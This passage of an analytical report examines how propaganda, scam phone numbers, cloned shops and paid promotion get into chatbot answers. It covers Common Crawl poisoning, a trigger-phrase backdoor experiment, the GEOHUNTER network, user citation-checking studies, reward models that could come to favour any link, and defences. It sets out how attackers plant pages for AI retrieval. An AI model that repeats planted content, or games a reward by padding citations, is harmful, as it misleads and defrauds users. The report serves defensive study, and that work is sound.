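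Countries other than Russia also have an interest in grooming chatbots. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a case that the Guardian reported in August 2026. A website posing as an American think tank published a hundred reports, totaling more than half a million words, in nine days. An advertising firm created the site, and the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The Guardian called the site an effort to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. The payments make intent easier to establish than it is for Pravda, but they don't show that any chatbot's answers changed.

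### Propaganda in the training data

Most of this evidence concerns pages that chatbots find when they search. Grooming could also work through training, and a model that learned a false story in training can repeat it without a link to check. *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), looked for propaganda in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

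Common Crawl adds roughly 2 billion pages a month, so 40,000 pages are at most 0.002% of one month's crawl. Even that share could matter for a story that appears almost nowhere else. But a page can change an answer only if the developer uses that part of the archive, the page isn't removed as duplicate or low-quality text, the model learns something from it, and later training doesn't undo the effect. DFRLab established only that Pravda's pages are in the archive. It couldn't test whether a model had memorised them, because the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on text up to December 2023 and most Pravda articles are newer.

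DFRLab's results for older propaganda show how unpredictable these steps are. DFRLab gave Llama the opening of a 2023 RT article about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times, and the model completed the article almost word for word. But DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Many pages from a Chinese operation called Glassbridge were archived without their text, which loads only in a browser.

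Even word-for-word recall doesn't show how a model will answer a user. A model that can recite the RT article may also have learned that the story is false, and it needs to know the story to debunk it. DFRLab tested a base model, not the kind that the public talks to. DFRLab also cites an experiment by Anthropic and two British institutes in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model. Those documents trained models to write gibberish after a rare trigger phrase, and nothing else in the training data contradicted that pattern. Changing a model's answers about Ukraine is presumably much harder, because millions of ordinary articles cover the subject.

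There is better evidence that state media can influence models through training without grooming. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) summarises a *Nature* paper about this effect, mainly in China. According to NPR, models gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English, and the researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little press freedom. A government that controls most of the news in a language controls much of what models learn from in that language, whether or not it intends to influence chatbots.

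Developers can remove known propaganda before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered out the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions. Filtering by site doesn't remove copies of the same stories on sites not yet listed.

### Grooming or scarcity

"Grooming or data voids" combines two questions, what the operators intend and what their pages achieve. Audits of chatbot answers can't establish intent, because an operator who tries to groom chatbots may fail, and a site whose owner built it to collect payment from the Kremlin may fool a chatbot by accident. Internal instructions or contracts would be much stronger evidence, as in the Israeli case. Without these, researchers could check whether the network increasingly favours languages and subjects with few reliable pages. In early 2025 its Basque site seemed to carry nothing specific to the Basque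 Country, which looks more like indiscriminate copying than careful targeting.

Measuring the effect of the Pravda pages would require comparing a chatbot's answers to the same questions with and without them. An AI company could do this by removing the Pravda sites from its search results. If the chatbot still repeated the same stories from RT, the Pravda network would be adding little. To test the effect on training, a developer could train two copies of a small model, one with the Pravda pages and one without. Outside audits can't measure how often real users ask questions that lead to such pages, but the companies could report it.

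In the most useful test of the two supposed causes, researchers would sort stories by how many reliable pages cover them, then question the chatbot about each story with and without the Pravda pages available. If it made as many errors without those pages, the scarcity of reliable pages alone would be the better explanation. If the Pravda pages caused errors even on well-covered stories, the network would have more influence than the audits so far suggest. The pages probably do harm mainly where reliable ones are missing. That would fit a working paper, mentioned by NPR, in which Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

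In that case both explanations would be right. Jepp Hansen, an invented Danish pilot said to have died, got into chatbots' answers because no reliable page mentioned him. But somebody in Russia first had to make him up, and other sites had to repeat the story before anyone at the Danish Defence Command had a reason to deny it.

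## Scams and paid promotion found in AI answers

When a chatbot gives someone a scammer's phone number, that person can find a fraudulent charge on their credit card the next day. It is less clear whether the story of an invented Danish pilot harmed any readers.

### A call about a cruise shuttle

The Washington Post's *Google’s AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) describes how a scammer deceived Alex Rivlin, who runs a real estate company in Las Vegas. Rivlin needed a shuttle to a Royal Caribbean cruise ship and couldn't find the company's phone number in its app, so he searched Google and called a number highlighted in the AI summary. The person who answered knew the prices and pick-up points of the cruise line's shuttles in Venice, plausibly explained the fees Rivlin questioned, and offered to waive the shuttle charge. Rivlin agreed to pay $768, although he noticed an unfamiliar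 company name on the card charge. Two bogus charges appeared the next day, and he cancelled the card and got them reversed.

Evidence supports every step of this case. A web forum listed the same number for several cruise lines, so somebody had planted it. The Post's reporter and Mike Blumenthal, a search analyst, found that both Google and ChatGPT gave it as the customer service number for other lines, including Disney and Princess. Somebody also charged Rivlin's card. Only his account connects the AI summary to his call, but the later checks make that account credible.

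Royal Caribbean says it shows its real number on its websites, apps and invoices, so this was probably not a data void. Unlike in most of the live tests, a true number was available, but the AI answer still gave the false one at least once. Google replied that its results effectively direct people to official numbers for common searches, and called queries like these "rarer".

### False numbers for airlines and payment apps

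In December 2025 Aurascape, an AI security company, reported that Google's AI summaries were giving several false phone numbers for the airline Emirates, along with instructions for booking. iDrop News' *FBI Says ‘Take a Beat’ — And Don’t Trust AI Search for Numbers* describes two more of Aurascape's examples, in which Perplexity gave scammers' numbers for Emirates and British Airways reservations. Aurascape's lead researcher said that attackers had planted the numbers, rather than the models making them up, and were "quietly rewriting the web that AI systems read".

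Aurascape believed it had found the first real campaign of this kind, but the Post had described the same method four months earlier. The examples are AI answers to the researchers' own questions. They show that the answers repeated planted numbers, but they don't document any losses.

The largest count of planted numbers comes from "Dark Sourcery", Vigilance Security's September 2026 report. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), the report's three researchers built a system that detected active attacks on 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. Thousands of new posts appeared every day, some on government and university websites. Globes gives no figure for how often chatbots repeated the planted numbers.

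Unlike the call centre that Rivlin reached, the ones in this report offer to help with ordinary requests, such as cancelling a flight, but charge far more than the official price. Customers who get their flight cancelled may never learn that they overpaid a stranger, so complaints to banks and the police will miss many of these victims.

OpenAI closed the researchers' report as "not reproducible", saying that a model's responses vary from one query to the next. Chen and Koudas's logs also showed this variation, which is a good reason not to infer a rate from a few screenshots. But a false number can do harm even when it is hard to reproduce. If it appears in one answer out of 50 and 10,000 people ask, it reaches 200 of them.

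Scammers also seem to target people in a hurry. Help Net Security's *The scam economy has found its AI upgrade* describes an internal test by the security company F-Secure, in which ChatGPT gave fraudulent airline phone numbers during a winter storm that cancelled more than 5,000 US flights. Our traveller with the cancelled Aldermere flight would be asking at such a time. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* found scam numbers in searches for help with Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App, and warns that an AI summary may present one as a "key contact". Some targets wanted to report a fraud, so they risked losing money twice. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) summarises a similar warning from Wired about impostors who try to get callers' payment details.

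Most wrong phone numbers in AI answers may not be scams. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* counted every incorrect number, and an incorrect number can be out of date or belong to another office, so the 36% is weak evidence about fraud. Measuring fraud would require asking AI models about a fixed list of companies, calling every wrong number and recording who answers.

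### Copies of real shops

Scammers also get chatbots to recommend fake shops. In June 2026 Ask Silver, a service that checks suspected scams, told the Guardian that ChatGPT had linked to copies of the websites of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. Shah (2026) reports in *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* that the copies offered discounts of up to 80%, took customers' payment details and delivered nothing.

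Android Authority adds that the scammers exploited Russell & Bromley's disappearance as an independent retailer. When a business stops trading under its own name, people keep asking where to buy from it, but the honest pages that answer them go out of date. This resembles the data voids that Golebiewski and boyd trace to outdated terms, although here the business is outdated rather than the term.

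A chatbot that searches the web can find a fake shop soon after a search engine indexes it, even if the shop wasn't in the model's training data. Anna Jones of Ask Silver said it was possible that someone had "poisoned" ChatGPT, which Futurism takes to mean malicious text in the training data, but the examples can be explained without that.

Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeits, ran a more systematic test in September 2026. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account. In two rounds, Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, such as Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset. It asked where to buy the brand online, which other sellers carried it and which regional websites it had. Risky sites appeared in about 9% of the 6,795 answers. The rate was 15% for Perplexity,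 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini.

Podqi counted every answer that mentioned a risky site, even one that told the shopper to avoid it. Of these answers, 57% recommended the site, 34% included it without comment and 9% warned against it. So about 5% of all the answers recommended a risky site, which measures the danger better than the 9% that mentioned one. ChatGPT warned in 24% of its risky answers. If each chatbot gave a third of all the answers, ChatGPT supplied most of the warnings, and the other two warned in only about 3% of their risky answers.

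"Risky" sites include shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses. No one can be cheated through an abandoned address today, but a scammer could buy it later. The rate for impostor shops alone would be lower than 9%, but Antipov doesn't report it. Podqi also earns money from brands that worry about these sites, which gives it a reason to prefer the broad definition.

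The risk also varied with the question. When Podqi asked about international shipping or regional websites, 16% of the answers contained a risky site. If a brand had no regional shop, the chatbots sometimes made one up. Perplexity called an unrelated website the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. Well-known brands had risky links about half as often as smaller ones, perhaps because smaller brands have fewer honest pages to compete with the false ones. Podqi's chief executive advised shoppers to verify a site before they enter card details (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*).

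The share of answers with a risky site fell from 12% to 7% between the two rounds. The companies may have improved their products, or some of the sites may have gone offline. Two measurements in one month don't show which explanation is right, and they are too few to establish a trend.

### Phishing pages in search answers

Phishing sites imitate login pages to steal passwords. Netcraft, which sells detection and removal of such sites, found in 2025 that models invented addresses for login pages. Its August 2026 report, *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, tested assistants that search the web. Netcraft asked questions such as how to access an online account with a particular brand, and got 2,905 responses containing 20,706 links. It classed 0.28% of the links (about 58) as malicious, and 1.7% of the responses (about 49) contained at least one. Perplexity returned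 more malicious links than any other assistant tested.

Netcraft's earlier test had found that 34% of the domains in the answers did not belong to the brands. That figure is a share of domains, and it includes unregistered addresses and those of unrelated businesses. The later figure of 1.7% is a share of responses, and it counts only sites that attackers control, so the drop doesn't mean that AI tools became 20 times safer.

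For the same reason, Netcraft's 1.7% doesn't conflict with Podqi's 9%. Netcraft left out dead addresses, which Podqi counted, and a bank's login page is probably easier to find than a small brand's shop in another country. Both studies asked only questions that scammers have a reason to target, so neither rate applies to chatbot answers in general.

### A network that promotes brands to AI assistants

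The paid promotion industry is much larger than these scams, and most of its customers are lawful businesses. They pay for articles written for AI assistants to find and repeat. The $14 purchase at Fudan showed that one such order can work. *GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the industry on a far larger scale by mapping a network of accounts on three Chinese publishing platforms, Bilibili, Baijiahao and 360kuai.

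The researchers started with two articles they had ordered from a GEO company to promote a firm that doesn't exist, the only articles they knew to be paid for. They listed the other brands promoted by the accounts that had posted these articles, then searched the platforms for those brands to find more accounts. They counted an account as part of the network if it had posted in 2025 or later and showed at least one of three signs of coordination: promoting several clients, copying another account's titles, or posting about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. They then repeated the process with the new accounts.

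Tang and colleagues identified 3,755 accounts this way and collected articles from 2,016 of them. Excluding 31 genuine news outlets left 1,985 accounts and an estimated 466,357 promotional articles, most of them on Bilibili and Baijiahao. The network is probably larger, since they estimate their search reached about two thirds of the Bilibili accounts it could have found.

The number of promotional articles is an estimate, because Tang and colleagues have receipts for only two of them. Only 11% of the rest name a known client in the title. Software classified most of the others by the form of the title or its resemblance to other promotional titles. A human annotator agreed with the result for 89% of 153 articles, but some of that agreement would arise by chance. After correcting for chance, the agreement is about halfway between guessing and perfect. It is safe to say that there are hundreds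 of thousands of promotional articles, but the exact number is uncertain.

The check on the accounts is only weak evidence that the researchers' rule works. An annotator judged that 65 of 72 accounts belonged to the network and seven were ordinary. The rule also accepted 65 accounts, but only 60 of those (92.3%) belonged to the network, compared with 90.3% if it had accepted all 72. It let in five of the seven ordinary accounts, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that seven are too few to show how well it excludes outsiders.

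The timing of the posts is better evidence that somebody coordinates them. For the median client on Bilibili, an account's posts fell in the same week as another account's posts about that client 61.5% of the time. When the researchers shifted each account's schedule at random, the figure dropped to 29.4%. On another platform, Baijiahao, one account had published 17 articles, and 16 of them had the same titles as articles on the Bilibili account that carried the researchers' order. The median gap between the two copies was half a minute. The timing doesn't show who runs the accounts, or whether they belong to one company or to several that share them.

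The median Bilibili account in the network had nine followers, compared with 913 for the genuine news outlets found in the search. Tang and colleagues conclude that the accounts have "almost no readers" and depend on search engines and AI assistants to find their articles. That fits the Bilibili accounts, but the median Baijiahao account had thousands of followers, and the assistants cited Baijiahao accounts far more often.

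Consumer goods made up 36% of the articles for lesser-known clients, health products 17% and financial services 14%. The typical article is written as an answer to a buyer's question, such as which liver tablets are best, and ranks the client first. A bicycle maker that pays for such a list misleads readers about who is recommending its bicycles, even if the bicycles are good and it isn't stealing card details. With health products, the advice itself can also do harm. An assistant cited one page that claimed a supplement's "lung-clearing effect" was 87% ahead of its rivals. Another page told patients with fatty liver to choose a brand with clear clinical data, named the client as an example and urged them to keep taking it.

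### How many cited pages come from the network

To find out whether assistants use these articles, Tang and colleagues put ten buyers' questions to nine assistants in October 2026, usually three times each. For the nine questions about products and services, the assistants cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could retrieve. Whether a page counts as the network's depends on the level of attribution:

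- At the strict level, a known network account wrote the page. This was true of 4.5% of the pages.
- The extended level adds pages on any website whose title closely matches a network article for the same client, or whose byline names a network account. This raised the share to 7.2%.
- The broad level adds every page that names the client at all, which raised it to 20%.

If a question were about liver tablets, for example, an article by a network account would count at the strict level, and a copy of it on a news portal would count at the extended level. A pharmacist's warning against the brand would count only at the broad level, even though nobody paid for it. The strict figure leaves out some of the network's work, while the broad figure includes pages the network had no part in. Removing genuine news pages and accidental matches lowers the strict and extended shares to 3.9% and 5.8%.

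The broad level might not be an upper limit, although Tang and colleagues treat it as one. If an unlisted website carried a copied article promoting another client of the network, all three levels could miss it.

The table shows the three levels for each assistant, in percent. The last two columns come from a separate test with 14 other questions. In that test, the researchers recorded whether each answer named the client or the leading brand in the category.

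| Assistant | Strict | Extended | Broad | Answers naming the client | Answers naming the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin | 18 | 22 | 38 | 46 | 76 |
| Metaso | 5 | 8 | 25 | – | – |
| Gemini | 2 | 4 | 18 | 64 | 79 |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 0 | 16 | 43 | 62 |
| Yuanbao | 0 | 2 | 15 | 38 | 67 |
| 360 AI Search | 1 | 7 | 15 | 74 | 64 |
| Google AI Mode | 0 | 5 | 13 | 57 | 62 |
| Google AI Overviews | 2 | 3 | 13 | 59 | 71 |
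| DeepSeek | 0 | 2 | 5 | 36 | 64 |
| All | 4.5 | 7.2 | 20 | 52 | 68 |

Baidu owns both Wenxin and Baijiahao, and Wenxin took 27% of its citations in this test from Baijiahao. Most of the other assistants instead cited copies of the network's articles on other websites. Tang and colleagues write that every assistant cites the network's articles, but the evidence for ChatGPT is weak. None of the pages it cited came from a known account or matched a network article, and the 16% at the broad level could all be ordinary coverage of the brands.

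These shares don't describe Chinese AI answers in general, let alone English ones. The researchers wrote their questions to match articles the network had already published, so they looked where it was most active. For ChatGPT and Gemini, they tested old models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) through APIs. They couldn't test Doubao, which blocks access from outside mainland China.

The network was at its most effective for one client, a bicycle brand. Between June 2024 and September 2026, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles that named the brand, and many placed it at the top of a supposedly traditional ranking of "one king and four queens". When the researchers asked Wenxin to rank makers of road bikes, it repeated this ranking in two of three runs, and more than half of the references in those answers had the brand or the ranking in their titles. A model that takes those pages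 for independent opinions will treat the ranking as settled. Google's AI Overviews instead named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

### Why being named doesn't prove influence

The naming test covered 14 clients with long-running campaigns. Eight assistants gave 334 answers, of which 52% named the client and 68% named the category leader. Clients were named about three quarters as often as leaders, but this does not prove that a small brand can buy that much visibility.

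But measuring the effect of the paid articles would require knowing how often assistants would have named the client without them. Some clients are real businesses with customers and press coverage, so a model may have learned about them in training. The useful comparison would be a similar small brand that doesn't pay for promotion, not the category leaders, which are already famous.

ChatGPT's answers to the first nine questions named the client 26% of the time, although ChatGPT cited no page that the researchers could trace to the network at the strict or extended level. Those mentions must have come from somewhere else, or from copies that the researchers failed to recognise.

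In the same test, assistants named the client in 59% of answers that cited a page mentioning it, and in 15% of answers that didn't. Planted articles would produce such a gap, but so would popularity, because a popular brand appears on more pages and a model is more likely to name it even without citing one.

Clients who published more articles were not named more often, and Tang and colleagues found the same in a further test of 40 clients. This could mean that the articles have no effect, or that the clients had already published so many that extra ones added nothing. In laboratory tests, the first few planted pages had most of the effect, and all 14 clients had published far more than a few. Results did vary by subject. Assistants named the client in at least 79% of answers in five categories, including exam preparation, and in at most 17% in four, including cat food and air conditioners.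 Tang and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

With only 14 questions, the gap between clients and leaders is uncertain. The data are consistent with assistants naming clients anywhere from 37 percentage points less often than leaders to seven points more often.

The network had less influence where an official record existed. When the researchers asked whether a stock-advice company it promoted was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned a penalty from the regulator, although a fifth of the answers also cited a network article in the company's defence. But when they asked which GEO companies were good, 21 of 25 answers named at least one that advertises through the network.

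To test fairly whether paid promotion changes AI answers, researchers could invent 20 harmless products, pay for articles about ten chosen at random, and ask AI models about all 20 product categories before and after the articles appear.

### After the consumer-rights broadcast

The Chinese television programme that got AI models to recommend the invented Apollo-9 wristband aired on 15 March 2026 and used ranked lists as its main example. Tang and colleagues' records show that the share of the network's promotional articles on Bilibili with rankings as titles fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while the share with titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. The number of accounts publishing promotional articles each month didn't fall.

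The bicycle brand kept using rankings until the end of August. In early September, 71 of 80 new articles took other forms. Many were supposed corrections that warned readers that rankings and AI answers were misleading, then presented the brand's "real" standing. The switch came within days of a bulletin from the Chinese internet regulator criticising this kind of marketing.

The network may have switched from ranked lists to questions to avoid detection, but the dates can't prove it. Clients may have asked for different articles, or the writers may have noticed that questions worked better. If the network was avoiding detection, a filter that looks for ranked lists is already out of date, but the network's members still tend to post about the same client in the same week.

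### Older tricks on search engines

Fake support numbers and paid articles both predate chatbots. Gizmodo notes that con artists planted false numbers for Google Search to find for years before they turned to AI. Blumenthal told the Post it was "like shooting sitting ducks" to use 30-year-old techniques on the new answer engines.

Older search spam usually required the spammer to run or hack websites and build links to them, so that a page rose in the rankings and people clicked on it. To influence an AI answer, a spammer may only need to publish an article on a platform that the AI's search already uses, and nobody has to click on it.

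The products being promoted also seem to have changed. Tang and colleagues compared their network with earlier studies of search spam, most of which found gambling, sex, drugs or counterfeits. Ordinary commerce made up at most 22% of what the spam promoted in those studies, but 96% of the network's articles for lesser-known clients. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because some of the older studies counted websites and others counted keywords or links, so the shares aren't comparable. Tang and colleagues also excluded 335 accounts that they judged to be a separate operation. The titles on those accounts mostly advertised fake after-sales hotlines, so the older kind of fraud is evidently still present on the same platforms.

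These findings don't show that chatbots are more dangerous for shoppers than search engines. Podqi tested only chatbots, so its 9% can't be compared with a rate for search engines. The audit by Zhang and colleagues compared the two on general questions and found that malicious websites were about as common in both.

### No estimate of total losses

No source supports an estimate of how much money people have lost to scams in AI answers. The closest figure is the FBI's total of nearly $893 million for 2025, reported in AI CERTs' *Scam Intelligence Report*. That total covers complaints involving AI in general, including scams unrelated to a chatbot's sources, such as voice clones that imitate a grandson in trouble. It doesn't separate out losses from planted phone numbers or fake shops.

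An estimate would need four numbers:

losses = people who ask × share who get a scam answer × share of those who pay × average payment

Podqi and Netcraft have each measured something like the share of people who get a scammer's number, but only for their own sets of questions. The Post gives one example of a victim's loss, the $768 that Rivlin paid. Nobody has published the share of people who pay after getting a scammer's number, and the total depends heavily on it. If a million people ask, 1% get a scammer's number and each victim pays $768, the losses come to $384,000 when one in 20 of them pays and $38,400 when one in 200 does.

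Banks and card companies could narrow this down by asking customers who report a fraud where they found the phone number. They would still miss people who hung up in time and those who paid an inflated fee and thought it was normal. Refunds also make losses harder to count. Rivlin was a victim, but his bank reversed the charges, so it isn't clear that he lost any money.

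## Whether people check the sources an AI gives them

How many people pay a scammer depends partly on how many check the phone number before they call it. If our traveller opens the link under the AI's answer, she will see that a stranger posted the Aldermere number on a forum, and she may hesitate to call. If she never opens it, the link can still mislead her by making the answer look researched.

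### What browsing records show

The best record of real behaviour is in Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, which covers 900 American adults who let researchers log the web pages they visited in March 2025. They ran 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of these produced an AI summary. On pages with a summary, they clicked on a source it cited in just 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. On pages without one, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

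Perhaps people click less on these pages because summaries tend to appear for questions that a sentence can answer. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, adjusting for the wording and length of each search and for each person's habits. People still clicked less when a summary appeared, though the gap was smaller for longer searches. They note that this doesn't prove the summaries caused the gap.

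The 1% is probably a little too low. The researchers didn't have the pages people saw, so they repeated the searches in April, when some summaries may have cited different sources. They also counted only the first three sources in each summary, and most summaries cited at least three.

A low click rate doesn't mean that people believed what they read. If the traveller distrusts the summary and types in Aldermere's address herself, which is the safest thing she could do, she is counted with people who lost interest and went to another site. If she believes the summary and leaves her browser to dial the number, she is counted as having ended her session. People ended their sessions on 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one, but nobody knows how many of them acted on what they had read.

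### Checking without opening the links

People seldom open the sources even when their task is to judge the answer. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) reports a study in which 12 students rated the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The highest click rate on references was about 12%, for ChatGPT, yet the students were satisfied with most of the chatbots. The sample is far too small to rank the chatbots, but the low click rates fit the browsing data.

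Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, ran a larger experiment in which checking was easy. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 suggested an answer to each question, with working links. The researchers made about half of the suggestions wrong. Participants earned a small bonus for accuracy and could use any other source, and they had a button that opened a Google search. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

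Some participants checked everything and others checked nothing, depending more on how much they already trusted chatbots than on the answer they were given. Those who did check mostly ran their own searches or asked another AI. The chatbot's own links made up only 1% of the pages they visited outside AI tools. (This is a share of pages visited, so it isn't comparable with the 1% of Google visits.) A study that counts only clicks on citations will therefore miss most of the checking.

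But while participants who consulted another AI tool got more answers right, those who visited ordinary web pages did not. This may be because the researchers had picked the most common mistake in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so anyone who searched could easily find it again. The traveller would have the same problem if the scammer had posted the false number on several sites. A second chatbot might not help her either, since Google and ChatGPT both gave the same false number for cruise lines.

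Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments by Aslett and others, published in 2024, in which people searched online to check news stories. Searching made them 18–22% more likely to rate a false or misleading story as true.

### What people say they do

Surveys give a much higher figure for clicking among people who use chatbots for news. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 4% of all respondents in 27 countries and territories say they "always or often" click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines. But only 9% of respondents used a chatbot for news, and among them the share is 42%, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

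If "often" means at least half the time, and everyone asks the same number of questions, then at least 21% of chatbot answers about news should lead to a click. In the logs, 1% of Google's summaries did. The two figures are for different products and years, and people who get news from a chatbot tend to be unusually interested in news, so they may click more. However, the Reuters Institute warns that people misremember what they do and tend to give answers that sound good, so they may overstate how often they click.

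In the same survey, only 20% of people said they trusted news from AI chatbots, but much of the distrust comes from people who don't use chatbots and so are unlikely to be misled by them. Among people who use chatbots, 44% said they trusted such news, compared with 17% of those who don't.

A third of people who use chatbots for news said they ask the chatbot how reliable a source is. This may be worse than opening the page, since Schuster and colleagues found that the kind of source the models they tested relied on sometimes differed from the models' stated preference. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of checking data that an AI tool had extracted from documents. People given explanations written by a language model could judge the answers quickly but were less likely to notice errors.

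### How much trust a citation adds

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a March 2024 experiment with 303 people on how citations affect trust in an AI's answers. Each participant asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and got answers of up to three sentences. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, one or five citations, shown as small numbers after each answer. For some participants the citations were relevant search results, and for others they were random web addresses left over from other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

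The average rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so most of the increase came from the first citation.

Participants could see a source's web address only by moving the mouse over its citation number, which they did for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. Ding and colleagues call this checking the citation, though it doesn't require opening the page. Participants gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. This doesn't show that seeing the source reduced their trust, because people who already doubted an answer had more reason to look.

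Answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than answers with relevant ones, after adjustment for age, education and other differences. The irrelevant addresses are unlikely to have caused this. Nobody looked at the address in nine answers out of ten, so in those answers a random citation looked the same as a relevant one. Random citations could have pulled the overall average down by 0.27 only if they lowered the score of each checked answer by about 2.7 points on average. But checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations. Most of the gap is probably a chance difference between the groups. The analysis also treated ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes chance differences look more significant than they are.

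In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 Americans in March and April 2024. Participants read answers that Google's AI had given to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. One group saw the answers with links and another saw the same answers without them. The links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale and willingness to share the answer by 0.12 points. The effect on trust was larger among people without a college degree, but overall it was about a third of what Ding and colleagues found, relative to the length of the scale.

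For some answers, the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one, which made no detectable difference to trust. They conclude that citations raise trust even when they are "incorrect or hallucinated", but they changed only one link per answer, so the result is mostly evidence that people don't notice one bad link among good ones.

A better test is a mistake Google actually made in an answer about how governments fight inflation. The answer included measures against deflation, such as cutting taxes, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". People who saw the answer with its links trusted it more than people who saw it without them.

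Li and Aral also report that people with more trust in the answers clicked more. But they counted every click on the page, including clicks on the rating questions, so this doesn't show that people who trust the answers more open more sources.

### Votes for answers with more links

People also prefer answers with more citations when they compare two answers side by side. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes between March and May 2025 on a public website where visitors ask a question, get answers from two unnamed search-augmented models and choose the better one. They analysed the votes with a standard formula for contests between pairs:

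P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s + βx))

Here, s is how much stronger model A is than model B overall, x is how much more of a given feature A's answer has, on a normalised scale, and β is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. For the number of citations, β was 0.21.

The researchers had a language model check whether each cited page in about 800 conversations supported the claim it was cited for. Supporting citations had a β of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. Between two equally strong models, one extra unit of either kind raises a model's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, so voters apparently didn't penalize them either.

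Longer answers may explain part of this correlation, since voters also preferred those and they have room for more citations of every kind. The automatic checker may also have misjudged some pages as irrelevant. Still, if voters had been opening the links, one would expect a much bigger difference between citations that support a claim and citations that don't.

These preferences could make chatbots worse if developers trained on them. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer, and then adjust the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A reward model trained on these votes would probably score an irrelevant link almost as highly as a supporting one. The chatbot could then raise its score by adding any link at all, which is easier than finding a page that supports the claim. Like exam-style grading, this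 would reward looking confident over honestly saying "I couldn't find it". The votes show only a correlation between links and winning, but a reward model can learn to reward whatever goes along with winning, whether or not it caused people to vote that way.

Miroyan and colleagues published the votes, so any developer can use them, but they don't name a developer that trains a search product this way. A developer could also avoid the problem by paying graders to open every link before they choose.

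### From a planted page to a payment

None of these studies tracks whether a planted page leads people to believe something false or to pay money. Yazan and colleagues come closest, since they recorded both what people checked and whether those people ended up with the wrong answer. But the wrong answers came from a chatbot's ordinary mistakes, and nobody stood to lose money by believing them.

The results can't simply be combined to fill the gap. The browsing logs cover real searches but not what people believed. The experiments by Ding and colleagues and by Li and Aral isolate the effect of a citation on trust, but they measure trust with ratings on a scale, not with real decisions such as whether to hand over a card number. The survey records what people remember doing or like to think they do. The studies also used different people, questions and products, and most of the products are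 now old.

Estimates of harm therefore leave out whether readers believe the AI's answer. Chen and colleagues' most effective attack won a recommendation in 37% of cases, but some readers would have ignored it or looked for a second opinion, so the share deceived could be anywhere from zero to 37%. The browsing data also don't show that 99% of people believe whatever they read in an AI summary.

An experiment could measure this step safely. Researchers could ask volunteers to get a refund from an invented airline like Aldermere, and give some of them a chatbot answer with a planted phone number that connects to the researchers. They could then record who opened the link in the answer, who called, and who read out the details of a dummy card supplied for the test. People are probably less careful with a dummy card than with their own, so the results would be more useful for comparing kinds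 of answers than for estimating how many real travellers would pay.

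## What tests of countermeasures have found

If few readers check a phone number before they call it, most of the protection has to come from whoever controls what goes into the answer. Researchers have tested defences at several steps, from choosing sources to inspecting the finished report. Most help, but they either let some planted pages through or also reject genuine ones.

### Blocking sites that anyone can edit

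The Cornell Tech attack added a sentence to an editable page, so the simplest defence is to keep the agent from reading editable pages. Zhang and colleagues tried this by running all 176 questions through Co-STORM again with eight platforms for user-generated content blocked. This stops the attack completely on those platforms, because the agent never receives the altered pages.

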